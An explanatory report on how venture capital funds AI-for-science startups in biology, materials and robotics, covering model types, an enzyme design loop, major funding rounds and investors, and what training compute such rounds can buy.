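# Venture funding of AI for science: how it shapes computing and data for biology, materials and robotics models

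## What are AI-for-science startups and what do they build?

AI-for-science startups are young private companies whose main product is, or depends on, AI models trained for scientific discovery or physical work. Some design proteins for drug companies, some search for new alloys or superconductors, and some write software that controls robots. They pay for computers, laboratories and staff by selling shares to investors, usually years before they have much revenue.

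Universities and governments built much of the field these companies have entered. The *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's yearly survey, counts about 80,150 AI-related publications in the natural sciences in 2025, roughly 26% more than in 2024. Most AI models for science still come from academic and government institutions, while companies dominate general-purpose AI.

### Five kinds of model

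A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists write it as a string of letters, one per amino acid. Developers train a **protein language model** on millions of these strings, much as they train a text model on words. *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models* (2026) compares two common training methods, filling in hidden letters and predicting the next letter in the chain. Neither method requires labels describing what the proteins do. ESM-1b, an early gap-filling model, learned patterns of structure and function from 250 million unlabeled sequences, according to *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026). Given a sequence, a gap-filling model outputs a probability for each amino acid at each position, and researchers use these probabilities to score mutations. A mutation is reasonable to try if the model gives the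 new amino acid a higher probability than the original. Models that predict the next letter can also write new proteins from scratch.

**Structure predictors** take the same string and predict the three-dimensional positions of the protein's atoms. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, whose development earned a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A protein's shape largely determines what it can bind to, so drug designers use these models to discard candidates that seem unlikely to bind to their target. The nonprofit research organization Biohub (2026) released ESMFold2 in May 2026, along with a new protein language model, ESMC. In Biohub's own tests, ESMFold2 matched or beat AlphaFold 3 at predicting how antibodies and other proteins fit together.

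**Models of cell response**, often called virtual cells, predict a cell's state after a change such as a drug or an altered gene. Their inputs are the proposed change and a description of the cell, such as which of its genes are active. A reliable model would let a biologist screen thousands of drugs on a computer and test only the promising ones. Stanford HAI describes virtual cells as a new frontier of 2025 and notes that researchers still have to check the predictions by experiment.

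Materials scientists and chemists use **models that predict energies and forces between atoms**, called machine-learned interatomic potentials. A model takes a list of atoms and their positions and outputs the potential energy *E* of the arrangement. The force on each atom is the negative derivative of *E* with respect to that atom's position. A computer can then use Newton's equation of motion to move every atom a tiny step, and repeat the process to simulate the material melting, reacting or conducting heat. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) explains that the training examples come from quantum-mechanical calculations, usually density functional theory (DFT), which is accurate enough to train on but slow. The trained model imitates DFT much faster. These models are typically many orders of magnitude smaller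 than language models.

The quality of the imitation depends on the training examples. Two early general-purpose models, M3GNet and MACE-MP-0, learned mostly from the interiors of solids and had difficulty with surfaces, according to *A New Paradigm for Computational Chemistry* (2026). A later model, UMA, learned from half a billion structures. Another model, MatterSim-v1, predicted the vibrations of about 10,000 semiconductors with errors smaller than the difference between two standard versions of DFT.

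**Robot control models**, which researchers call vision-language-action models, take in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and output commands that move the robot. The definition in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) requires the model to generate the movement itself, which excludes systems that only choose from a set of ready-made skills. Researchers hope these models will handle things they have not seen. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a robot that has practiced picking up red pencils and should be able to pick up blue ones without more data collection and training. Current examples of these models include π0.7, from the startup Physical Intelligence, and the GR00T series, from the chipmaker NVIDIA. *HWAM* (2026) surveys both.

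### Why text from the internet does not suffice

Language models learned from what people had already written. The leading models of 2025 trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Periodic Labs* (Maini, 2026), a company profile published by the research arm of the investment firm Contrary. Maini argues that the facts a chemistry model needs were never online. Only an experiment can establish whether a compound superconducts (carries current without resistance) at a given temperature, and nobody has run most of those experiments. Researchers also seldom publish their failures, so a model that learns from the literature sees very few recipes that did not work. Some published numbers are too noisy to use. The founders of Periodic Labs, a startup looking for better superconductors, give the example of formation enthalpy, the energy needed to assemble atoms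 into a particular structure.

Contrary is an investor and the founders have something to sell, but others make the same complaint. Stanford HAI finds that biology has abundant DNA sequences (one open collection holds 9.3 trillion base pairs) but far less perturbation data. *AI-Driven Enzyme Engineering* lists scarce measurements of reaction rates, heat and structure among the obstacles to designing enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions. In robotics, pictures and captions from the web can teach a model what a cup is and where it belongs, but the movements of the arm have to come from recordings of robots at work, which *ZimaBlue* (2026) describes as comparatively limited.

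Companies buy or make training data. For models of atoms, they can generate much of it on computers by running more density functional theory (DFT) calculations. In other fields, someone has to do physical work to collect the data, but the new data can quickly improve a model. *High throughput mapping of kinase-substrate interactions with protein language models and phospho-PCA* introduced a new test of which proteins are targeted by a kinase, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other proteins. After training on the results, the paper's model could predict interactions for kinase-protein pairs on which it had previously done no better than chance.

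General-purpose language models have recently weakened one part of this argument. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, describes models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code, with laboratory evidence of binding across five targets. In August, Anthropic's Claude models had produced working binders for 14 of 15 targets, as eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports. These models can evidently propose good proteins, but they cannot tell which ones work. Anthropic had two contract laboratories measure 1,320 designs for the 15 targets, and lost another 120 because a sixteenth target clumped together during the test. Anthropic also compared specialized structure predictors as filters on an existing collection of 3,532 designed proteins, of which experiments had confirmed only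 391, or about one in nine, as binders.

### One design cycle from start to finish

Most of these companies run some version of a loop in which a model proposes candidates, a laboratory makes and tests them, and the results become training data. *A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering* (Singh, Lane and colleagues, 2025) is a university team's unusually complete account of one such loop. The team set out to improve a phytase, an enzyme added to animal feed to free phosphate that most animals cannot otherwise digest. The enzyme works poorly at neutral pH, which is a problem because parts of an animal's gut are not acidic.

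The team began with the enzyme's sequence and no measurements. It ranked possible mutations using a protein language model (ESM-2) and a statistical model of how related proteins vary, then used the rankings to choose 180 variants, each with one mutation. Robots built the altered DNA, put it into bacteria, grew the bacteria, extracted the enzyme and measured its activity. A full round took at most seven days. Of the first variants, 55% were more active than the natural enzyme, 23% by a statistically significant margin, and the best was 2.6 times as active.

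The team trained a second, much simpler model on those measurements and retrained it after every round. Each time, the model proposed variants with one more mutation, and the robots tested 90 per round. The best variant reached 7.5 times the natural enzyme's activity in the second round, 9 times in the third and 11.1 times in the fourth. The campaign took four weeks and 448 variants. When the team purified the best enzymes and measured them more carefully, one was about 26 times as active as the original at near-neutral pH.

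On another enzyme, the same team compared the model's picks with a biochemist's obvious way to build a triple mutant, which is to add a mutation to the best double mutant. Only 4 of the 36 triple mutants built that way significantly beat the best single mutant, compared with 74 of the 90 the model picked. But the model's scores correlated only weakly with measured activity. It was good at filling a batch with promising candidates but bad at predicting how well each one would do, so the team had to keep testing.

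The phytase work also shows how a loop can go wrong by optimizing enzymes for the conditions of the test. The improved enzymes turned out to need a chemical that the team had added to the test mixture for an unrelated reason.

### How the companies earn money

An AI-for-science startup can sell a way to propose ideas, sell a way to test them, or repeat both steps itself and keep the results.

Cradle sells software that drug and biotechnology companies use to design variants of their own molecules, typically with two to eight mutations at once. The customers then test the variants themselves. In *How does AI change the first round of antibody optimization?*, Cradle reports dozens of such first-round campaigns a year. It also runs a laboratory in Amsterdam, so even a software business in this field has to pay for lab equipment. Selling software can bring in revenue early, but the customer owns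 the drug.

Radical AI develops materials using prediction, large-scale simulation and robot-run laboratories in Brooklyn. Maini describes its first major application as alloys for hypersonic flight. Such a company stands to gain far more from one valuable discovery than a software supplier would, but it also pays for all the failures. Startups that develop their own drugs face a similar balance of risk and potential reward, but they wait longer for results because clinical trials take years.

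Ginkgo Bioworks, a listed company and so no longer a startup, sells laboratory capacity. Customers send instructions to its automated laboratory over the internet and get data back. OpenAI connected its GPT-5 model to the laboratory and had it search for cheaper ways to make proteins outside living cells. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the cost of production by 40%. In *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, a podcast from the venture firm Sequoia Capital, Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, says that automation takes laboratory work from 95% overhead to 90% chemicals, which a supplier can bill by use. Kelly is promoting his company's service, but the shift he describes is plausible.

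Companies mix these types. Periodic Labs wants to discover a superconductor and meanwhile sells its models to semiconductor firms.

### How venture finance works

A company that needs a laboratory before it has customers will find it hard to borrow, so it sells shares to venture capital firms instead. A venture capital firm raises most of the money for a fund from pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families, and agrees to return the proceeds after about ten years, often with a short extension. It invests during the first few years and spends the rest of the time helping the companies grow and selling its shares to larger companies, to other investors or on the stock market.

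A startup sells shares in rounds, starting with a seed round and continuing with Series A, Series B and so on. Each round sets a valuation, the implied price of the whole company. Periodic Labs raised $300 million in its seed round at a reported post-money valuation of $1.3 billion, which includes the new cash. The pre-money valuation was therefore $1 billion, and the new investors got about 23% of the company (300 divided by 1,300). Only the $300 million was money the company could spend. The next round depends on what the company has achieved by then, and Maini warns that several years without a clear scientific result would make each further round harder to justify.

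Venture returns are very uneven. Suppose a fund invests $20 million in each of 25 companies, $500 million in all, and wants to triple its money. Fifteen companies return nothing, and nine return exactly what the fund invested, a total of $180 million. The last company must then return $1.32 billion, 66 times the investment. If the fund owns 15% of that company at the end, the company must be worth $8.8 billion. Since nobody knows in advance which company will succeed, the fund looks for that potential in every company it backs. A steady business that might someday be worth $100 million is of little use to such a fund, however good its science.

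### Grants, company budgets and philanthropy

Governments also fund this kind of work through grants, without taking shares in return. One such grant supported the phytase project through a bioenergy research center, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence (AI), Synthetic Biology, and Robotics Combine to Improve Enzymes*. The team published its methods for anyone to copy.

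Established companies pay for research out of revenue. Businesses worldwide spent nearly $1.3 trillion on research and development of every kind in 2024, by Maini's figures, out of a global total of $2.9 trillion. The drug company Genentech has its own design loop for antibodies, which covered more than 1,800 variants against four disease targets over four rounds, according to an abstract on the website of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience. Genentech does not have to find a buyer for its shares within ten years, but the project competes with other possible uses of the company's money.

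Philanthropists can fund research without expecting their money back. Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg started Biohub, whose ESM protein models have had several kinds of funding. Researchers at Meta, Zuckerberg's company, built the early models on a corporate budget. One of them, Alex Rives, became chief scientist of a startup, EvolutionaryScale. Biohub then recruited the startup's team and made Rives its head of science. It released the newest ESM models as open source, according to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution to design disease target* (2026).

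## How much have investors put in, and who are they?

In June 2024 CuspAI, a British startup that trains models to design new materials, raised a $30 million seed round. One of its founders told Fortune (2025) that this was the largest seed round for a materials AI startup at the time. Periodic Labs raised a $300 million seed round in September 2025, and the drug design company Isomorphic Labs raised $5 billion in November 2026.

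### The main rounds

The table lists the largest rounds since 2024, with a few smaller ones for comparison. "Closed" means the company has announced that the share sale is complete. "Committed" means investors have promised the money but may pay it in stages. Entries marked "reported" or "in talks" are based on journalists' sources.

| Company | Date | Amount | Valuation | Lead investor | Status |
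|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biology** | | | | | |
| Xaira | Apr 2024 | over $1 billion | — | ARCH, Foresite | Committed |
| Isomorphic Labs | Mar 2025 | $600 million | — | Thrive Capital | Closed |
| Isomorphic Labs | May 2026 | $2.1 billion | — | Thrive Capital | Closed |
| Isomorphic Labs | Nov 2026 | $5 billion | undisclosed; about $50 billion reported | Greenoaks, Sequoia | Closed |
| Chai Discovery | Jul 2026 | $400 million | — | — | Closed |
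| Astromech | Aug 2026 | $20 million | $3.8 billion | — | Closed |
| Warp Sciences | Oct 2026 | $215 million | $865 million | Lightspeed | Closed |
| **Materials and automated science** | | | | | |
| Lila Sciences | Mar 2025 | $200 million | — | Flagship Pioneering | Committed |
| Lila Sciences | Sep–Oct 2025 | $350 million | over $1.3 billion | Braidwell, Collective Global | Closed |
| Lila Sciences | Jun 2026 | about $2 billion | $8.5 billion pre-money | CalPERS, NVentures | In talks |
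| Radical AI | Jul 2025 | $55 million | — | RTX Ventures | Closed |
| Periodic Labs | Sep 2025 | $300 million | $1.3 billion post-money | Andreessen Horowitz | Closed |
| Periodic Labs | Mar–May 2026 | at least $500 million | $7–7.5 billion | AMP | In talks |
| CuspAI | Sep 2025 | $100 million | $520 million | NEA, Temasek | Closed |
| CuspAI | Jul 2026 | $450 million | $2.6 billion | Kleiner Perkins, NEA | Closed |
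| Orbital Industries | May 2026 | $50 million | — | Plural | Closed |
| MegaRobo | Nov 2026 | $200 million | — | — | Closed |
| **Robotics and engineering** | | | | | |
| Figure | Sep 2025 | over $1 billion | $39 billion post-money | Parkway | Committed |
| Physical Intelligence | Nov 2025 | $600 million | $5.6 billion | CapitalG | Closed |
| Skild AI | Jan 2026 | about $1.4 billion | over $14 billion | SoftBank | Closed |
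| Project Prometheus | Nov 2025 | $6.2 billion | — | Jeff Bezos, in part | Reported |

The closed and committed rounds for biology and materials total about $11 billion. Isomorphic accounts for $7.7 billion of that, or 70%.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, started Isomorphic Labs in 2021, and Demis Hassabis runs both it and Google DeepMind. Isomorphic Labs (2026) confirmed the $5 billion round on its website on November 17, six months after announcing the $2.1 billion round. Together with the $600 million raised in 2025, the rounds total $7.7 billion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). The company did not disclose a valuation, but Bloomberg had earlier reported about $50 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks*. If that valuation includes the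 $5 billion, the new investors bought about a tenth of the company.

Investors bought their stakes in Isomorphic Labs before any of its drugs had entered a clinical trial. In January Hassabis expected the first trials by the end of 2026, but in November he declined to give Bloomberg an updated target. The company's press release lists uses for the $5 billion, including better models, more drug candidates, and the staff and systems to run trials, but gives no breakdown of the amounts.

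The other biology companies in the table are much smaller. Xaira, which also develops its own drugs, was the largest in 2024. Chai Discovery, which designs antibodies, announced its Series C in July (Dotson, 2026, *Chai Discovery nabs $400M Series C as AI-designed antibodies reach Big Pharma*). Kevin Weil, OpenAI's former head of science, founded Warp Sciences to build an automated laboratory in the US for drug chemistry that companies now send to China. *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a valuation of $865 million. Investors got about a quarter of Warp for their $215 million if the valuation includes that money, and about a fifth if it does not.

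In materials, CuspAI's valuation rose fivefold in ten months, from $520 million to $2.6 billion. Fortune (2025) based the first figure on a single source, and the company would not comment on it. The second comes from a funding round that CuspAI confirmed in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *CuspAI signs up Nvidia and Meta for AI materials push*). Orbital Industries, which also uses AI to look for new materials, raised $50 million (Kahn, 2026, *Orbital Industries, startup using AI to discover exotic new materials*) in a round led by the London venture firm Plural (Tech Times, 2026, *Orbital Industries Raises $50M to Use AI for Discovering Exotic New Materials*). In China, the laboratory robotics firm MegaRobo raised $200 million (Dotson, 2026, *China-based AI robotics biotech firm MegaRobo raises $200M to accelerate scientific discovery*).

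Robotics companies have raised larger rounds than materials companies, at far higher valuations. Physical Intelligence and Skild AI train models meant to control many kinds of robot, while Figure builds humanoid robots and the models that run them. Project Prometheus is harder to classify. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the company would apply AI to engineering and manufacturing, that Amazon founder Jeff Bezos would help run it, and that he had provided part of its $6.2 billion in funding.

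### Did the Lila and Periodic rounds close?

In spring 2026 reporters described two very large rounds in automated science. Neither appears to have closed by early December.

Lila Sciences, which builds robot-run laboratories for biology, chemistry and materials, was in talks in June to raise about $2 billion at a pre-money valuation of roughly $8.5 billion, more than six times the valuation in its last round. *Lila Sciences*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, names California's public pension fund (CalPERS) and Nvidia's venture arm (NVentures) as the main investors and says the terms were not final. On December 1, Amazon committed up to $100 million to Discovery Labs, a program in which Amazon's researchers will use Lila's models and robotic laboratories, Newsroom America reports. Amazon is funding this research as a partner, and the announcement does not mention it receiving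 Lila shares in return.

In March, Periodic was discussing raising $500 million at a valuation of $7 billion, according to Maini. By May the figures were at least $500 million and $7.5 billion, according to gentic.news, which summarizes a Forbes article based on three unnamed sources. In June, Maini could not confirm that the round had closed. In October, a long profile of Periodic's co-founder Liam Fedus in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), mentioned only the 2025 seed round. This is weak evidence that the new round had not closed, since companies sometimes announce a round months after closing it. For now, Periodic is known to have raised only the $300 million.

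### Valuation and cash

A company's valuation can be far higher than the money it has to spend. The biotech entrepreneur Ben Lamm and the geneticist George Church raised $20 million for Astromech at a valuation of $3.8 billion (Dina, 2026, *Astromech raised $20mn at a $3.8bn valuation*), so investors bought about half of one percent of the company. A few investors can set a valuation like this by paying a high price for a very small stake, and nobody has shown that the other 99.5% would sell at the same price. The figure also has some marketing appeal, because Astromech's model is supposed to learn from 3.8 billion years of evolution.

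Similar companies listed on the stock market have lower valuations. In June 2026 Recursion Pharmaceuticals, which uses AI and automated laboratories to find drugs, was worth $1.7 billion on annual revenue of $66 million. Schrödinger, which sells software for simulating molecules, was worth $1.1 billion on revenue of $256 million. Maini, who gives these figures, calls them a sobering comparison for Periodic. Together the two companies were worth $2.8 billion, a billion less than Astromech was worth in August.

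Private investors could still be right, because they are paying for the chance of a discovery, which current revenue does not measure. But private valuations rest on far fewer buyers than public ones, and sometimes those buyers are already involved. *Investing in Periodic Labs* (Midha, 2025) explains why Andreessen Horowitz backed Periodic's seed round. Anjney Midha, who wrote it, has since left the firm, and his new company, AMP, is reported to be leading Periodic's next round at nearly six times the price. He may know Periodic better than any outsider does, but because he is already involved, his offer is weaker evidence of its value than a stranger's would be.

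### A few companies get most of the money

Isomorphic's 70% share comes from a list chosen for its big rounds, so it exaggerates how concentrated the field is. The trade publication BioCentury offers a better test because it counted biotech venture rounds of every size. In its *AI biotechs punched above their weight in 1H26 venture megarounds* (2026), about 24% of the companies that disclosed how much they raised in the first half of 2026 described AI as a core part of their strategy. Seven of these AI companies and seven of the others raised megarounds of $200 million or more, so the AI companies were about three times as likely to raise one.

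The median AI biotech round was nevertheless smaller than the median round for biotechs without AI. A few AI companies raised far more, but their rounds hardly affect the median, which is the middle round when all are ranked by size. These megarounds don't show that calling a company "AI" makes it easier to raise money in general.

The ratio is fragile because it is based on only seven AI companies. If BioCentury had classified two of them as non-AI, the advantage would have fallen from three times to about two. The classification also depends on how companies describe themselves. Most drug companies now use some machine learning, and those that expect AI to attract investors have a reason to mention it.

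By the same count, investors are making fewer and larger investments across all of biotech. The number of venture deals in the first half of the year was close to its lowest for that period in a decade. Total funding can therefore grow while fewer teams get funded, and a founder who needs $10 million to test an idea may find it hard to raise in 2026 despite the large totals.

Uneven venture returns encourage this pattern, as do costs particular to this field. A company cannot train large models or build a robotic laboratory with a small round, so investors who believe in a plan to do both have to write a large check. The size of a round does not prove that the plan needs that much money.

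### Who invests, and what each investor wants

**Venture firms** lead most of the rounds in the table. They need the chance of an enormous return and a reason to think that OpenAI or Google will not do the same work first. Midha's reason, in September 2025, was that general AI models were still terrible at physics and chemistry, though they had become good at mathematics and code. General models have since improved at science.

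The record in drug discovery is less encouraging for these firms. Around the time of Lila's Series A, Axios' deals newsletter, *Pro Rata*, wrote that the billions invested in AI drug discovery had begun to look like "fool's gold." It quoted the Financial Times, which had found few AI-discovered drugs in late trials and none approved. As of November 2026, regulators still had not approved one. Lila's chief executive, Geoffrey von Maltzahn, argues that the earlier companies went wrong by mining old research, and that a company producing new data will do better. He is describing his own company, but the argument explains why investors disappointed by one generation of startups are funding another.

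**Parent and founding companies** want to keep a large stake while others share the cost. Flagship Pioneering, which starts biotech companies in-house, created Lila in 2023 and led its $200 million seed round. Alphabet and its venture arm GV have invested in all three Isomorphic rounds, and its other venture arm, CapitalG, joined in May. When outsiders such as Sequoia buy in, they also set a price for a business that Alphabet would otherwise have to value itself. Isomorphic has not said how much of the $7.7 billion came from Alphabet and its funds, but that part is closer to a corporate research budget than to venture capital.

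**Chipmakers and manufacturers** can gain even if their shares in a startup never pay off. Nvidia or its venture arm has backed Lila, Periodic, CuspAI and Radical AI, all of which need large amounts of computing, and Nvidia is supplying some of it to a research coalition that CuspAI leads. Backing four competitors makes more sense for a company that sells chips to all of them than for an investor betting on one winner. Samsung, Hyundai and the defense contractor RTX have invested directly or through venture arms, and they would be natural customers for better chip materials, batteries or alloys. Investing gives them an early look at what a startup finds.

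**Sovereign wealth funds** invest a country's savings, and most can wait longer for returns than a venture fund can. Singapore's Temasek has backed both Isomorphic and CuspAI. MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor, has backed Isomorphic, and a subsidiary of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority joined Lila's Series A. Some state investors also want the industry in their own country. The UK's Sovereign AI Fund bought a stake in London-based Isomorphic, and the British government backed Cambridge-based CuspAI. In the United States, Lila's investors include IQT, a nonprofit that invests in technology for the intelligence agencies.

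**Pension funds** need investments that grow for decades to pay future retirees. They usually invest in startups through venture firms, but the State of Michigan Retirement System and the Australian fund NGS Super bought into Lila's Series A directly, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025). CalPERS would be a much bigger example if Lila's next round closes on the reported terms. Investing directly avoids the venture firm's fees but leaves the pension fund more exposed to a single company, in a field where most companies have not yet sold much.

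**Wealthy individuals** can invest for any reason they like and have no fund to wind up. Bezos invested in Periodic's seed round alongside former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Google chief scientist Jeff Dean, according to Wilson Sonsini (2025), the company's law firm. Bezos's investment fund also backed CuspAI, and he is funding his own company, Project Prometheus, in a neighboring field.

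The same few investors appear across these groups, so a change of mind at Nvidia or Temasek would affect several supposedly independent companies at once. The overlap does not prove that the investors coordinate.

### Why the totals disagree

The total depends on which companies and rounds are counted. The closed and committed rounds in the table add up to $11 billion for biology and materials, $14 billion with robotics included, and about $20 billion with Project Prometheus as well. Adding the money Lila and Periodic are in talks to raise brings the total to nearly $23 billion, about twice the figure for biology and materials alone.

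Tranches, the installments of a funding round, cause another kind of error. Lila's Series A had two: $235 million in September 2025 and $115 million in October, for a total of $350 million. A tracker that recorded the first tranche and the $350 million total as separate rounds would count $585 million. The funding site raising.fi's *Lila Sciences Raises $350 Million in Series A Funding* lists many of the same investors but dates the whole round to June 4, 2026. Adding all three entries would give a total of $935 million, spread over two years, for a $350 million round.

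Even careful trackers disagree about details. Sacra lists Braidwell and Collective Global as new investors in Lila's October installment, but the September announcement had already named them as co-leads. The two main accounts of Lila's total funding agree on about $550 million, which suggests that errors about a single well-documented company are small. Errors grow when software collects thousands of rounds from news articles without human checking.

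Some of those articles treat talks as deals. PulseAugur's *Periodic Labs raises $500M at $7.5B valuation for AI science*, a summary written by a language model, says that Periodic "has secured" money that it was still negotiating for. Early reports can also give too low a figure. Fortune put Periodic's seed round at $200 million a few weeks before the company announced $300 million. *AI material discovery startup CuspAI reportedly raising $400M round* (Deutscher, 2026) covered CuspAI's talks in June, when Bezos's family office was expected to lead the round. The round closed in July at $450 million, led by two venture firms. A database that logged both versions as separate rounds would count $850 million for a round that raised $450 million.

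Lists of large rounds are also inconsistent. AlleyWatch's *The 12 Largest US Funding Rounds of July 2026* (2026) includes rounds of up to $10 billion. The largest round in AlleyWatch's *The 19 Largest Global Startup Funding Rounds of July 2026* (2026) is $2.8 billion, although a global list should also cover US rounds. AlleyWatch may not have counted the largest deal as a startup round, or may have added it later. Including that deal changes the month's total by more than $7 billion.

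Most of these errors inflate the total, but a few reduce it because some companies never disclose their rounds. BioCentury, for example, can compare only the amounts that companies make public. Totals of announced rounds can also include money that companies have not yet received. Xaira's billion and Lila's seed round were promises when they were announced, and the total does not show how much of either had been received by a given date.

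### Compared with public science and general AI

The US National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of medical research, has had a budget of about $48 billion a year. Biology and materials startups raised their $11 billion over a little more than two and a half years, or roughly $4 billion a year. That is about 9% of the NIH budget and less than 0.2% of what the world spends on research and development. The comparison somewhat overstates the startups' annual spending, because the NIH spends its budget each year, while Isomorphic may take several years to spend the $5 billion it just raised.

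Private funding is therefore too small to replace public funding. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described cuts of tens of billions of dollars to American health funding. That means at least $20 billion, almost twice what all the biology and materials companies in the table have raised. Executives from Lila and Nvidia were among those who criticized the cuts at a conference that week. Their companies have a stake in this funding because public grants pay to train the scientists they hire and for much of the basic biology their models learn from. Public data programs, including one led by Biohub, also give away data that startups would otherwise have to produce themselves.

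The startups have raised far less than general AI laboratories. Anthropic raised $30 billion in a single round in February 2026, nearly three times the startups' combined $11 billion. General AI laboratories also spend some of their money on science, as the protein designs from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models show, but neither company reports how much. A full account of private spending on AI for science would include that money and corporate programs like Amazon's, but no count of venture rounds includes either.

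## How much computing does the money buy?

The largest published biology models each used a few million dollars' worth of computing in their final training runs. A company with $300 million could pay for dozens of such runs. Computing becomes a large expense when the company also pays for experiments, simulations and its own supercomputer.

### How large the training runs are

The research institute Epoch AI compares AI models by their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them. Few developers publish this number, so researchers usually estimate it. For models built like language models, a common estimate is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token of training data. xTrimoPGLM-100B, a Chinese protein language model from 2023, has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 10²³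 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* gives the same figure.

An Epoch AI report from early 2024 found that the training compute of biology models had grown 8- to 10-fold a year over the previous six years. Epoch later expanded its data to 361 models and found that growth had slowed partway through. Training compute has grown about 3.7-fold a year since May 2021 for the largest protein language models, a group in which Epoch includes DNA models, and about 2.2-fold a year since May 2022 for specialized models such as AlphaFold. Epoch estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so biology models have been falling further behind.

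The slowdown is less certain than these numbers suggest. Only 163 of the 361 models have compute estimates, and Epoch fitted its trends only to models that ranked among the four largest of their type when they came out, which left 18 language models and 17 specialized ones. The true growth rate could be anywhere from 2.0- to 6.0-fold a year for language models and from 1.1- to 7.4-fold for specialized ones. When Epoch used the ten largest models instead of four, the order reversed, with compute growing 4.3-fold a year for specialized models and 2.7-fold for language models. Epoch also refitted the trends to random resamples of its data, and a steady trend fit some of them better than one with a slowdown.

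Epoch AI can count only models that have been described publicly. It thinks it is unlikely to have missed a very large one, because expensive models tend to perform well and attract attention. That argument works well for universities and for startups that want publicity, but less well for companies that keep their models secret. In a later survey of 1,196 biology models, Epoch acknowledges that it knows little about what biotech and drug companies build in-house. Some of the slowdown may therefore be due to developers publishing less.

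The largest recent public models do fit a slower trend. Evo 2, a DNA model that the nonprofit Arc Institute released in February 2025, has about 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, which took 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Eleven months later, the startup Basecamp Research released EDEN, which designs proteins and other possible treatments. The company says training the largest version took 1.95 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than Evo 2.

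According to Epoch, the largest biology training runs use about a hundredth as much computing as frontier runs. The largest run Epoch lists, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 220 times as much as Evo 2.

### What one run costs

A simple formula gives the number of hours of chip time that a run needs:

hours = FLOP / (chip speed × utilization × 3,600)

Chip speed is the maximum number of operations a chip can do per second. Utilization is the share of that maximum it achieves in practice, which is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip (GPU), can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% utilization, a run of 10²⁴ operations (FLOP) takes about 2.5 billion chip-seconds. Dividing by 3,600 gives about 694,000 chip-hours, which cost $2.1 million at $3 an hour.

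Epoch's survey says a run of this size costs in the "high millions of dollars," perhaps four times as much. It mentions the figure in passing, without a calculation, but lower utilization and higher prices could explain the difference.

Real training runs often fall well short of 40% utilization. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the company BioMap trained xTrimoPGLM-100B on 768 of Nvidia's older A100 chips from January 18 to June 30, 2023. If the chips ran the whole time, they ran for 3.0 million chip-hours at about 18% utilization. Evo 2 trained for several months on more than 2,000 H100s, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, although one month would have been enough at 40% utilization. If "several" means three, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP at Evo 2's pace would cost about $5.8 million at $3 per chip-hour. Some of the extra time may have gone into training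 smaller versions of the model.

Many customers also pay more than $3 an hour. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026), a guide published by the computing marketplace Akash, lists on-demand rentals at about $2 to $12 an hour. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists Amazon's prepaid blocks of H100 time at $5.97 an hour. At that price and 20% utilization, the cost reaches Epoch's range.

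| Utilization | Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours for 10²⁴ FLOP | Cost | Share of a $300 million round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $3.00 | 694,000 | $2.1 million | 0.7% |
| 20% | $3.00 | 1.39 million | $4.2 million | 1.4% |
| 20% | $5.97 | 1.39 million | $8.3 million | 2.8% |

Even the highest of these costs would take less than 3% of Periodic Labs' $300 million seed round. A training run as large as Grok 4's would cost about $1 billion under the lowest-cost assumptions, more than three times the round. So a startup with this much funding can afford to match any published biology model, but not to train a frontier language model from scratch.

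Chip rental prices can also change between when a company raises money and when it spends it. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. A startup that raised money in October and waited until March to rent chips got 28% fewer chip-hours for the same money. SemiAnalysis lists fundraising by AI companies among the sources of demand, so the investment boom has made computing more expensive for startups.

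### Where the rest of the computing goes

General AI companies spend most of their research computing budgets on work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, and for 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies, over roughly the following year. The rest went to trial runs at various scales, unreleased models and synthetic data.

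None of the three is a science startup. If the same shares applied to one, a model whose final run cost $8.3 million would need $37 million to $86 million of computing in total, or 12% to 29% of a $300 million round. A startup might spend less on trial runs because it can copy methods that others have published. Denain and Wu looked for this effect in two language model companies that trail the leaders, MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI did, but Z.ai's share was barely larger than OpenAI's.

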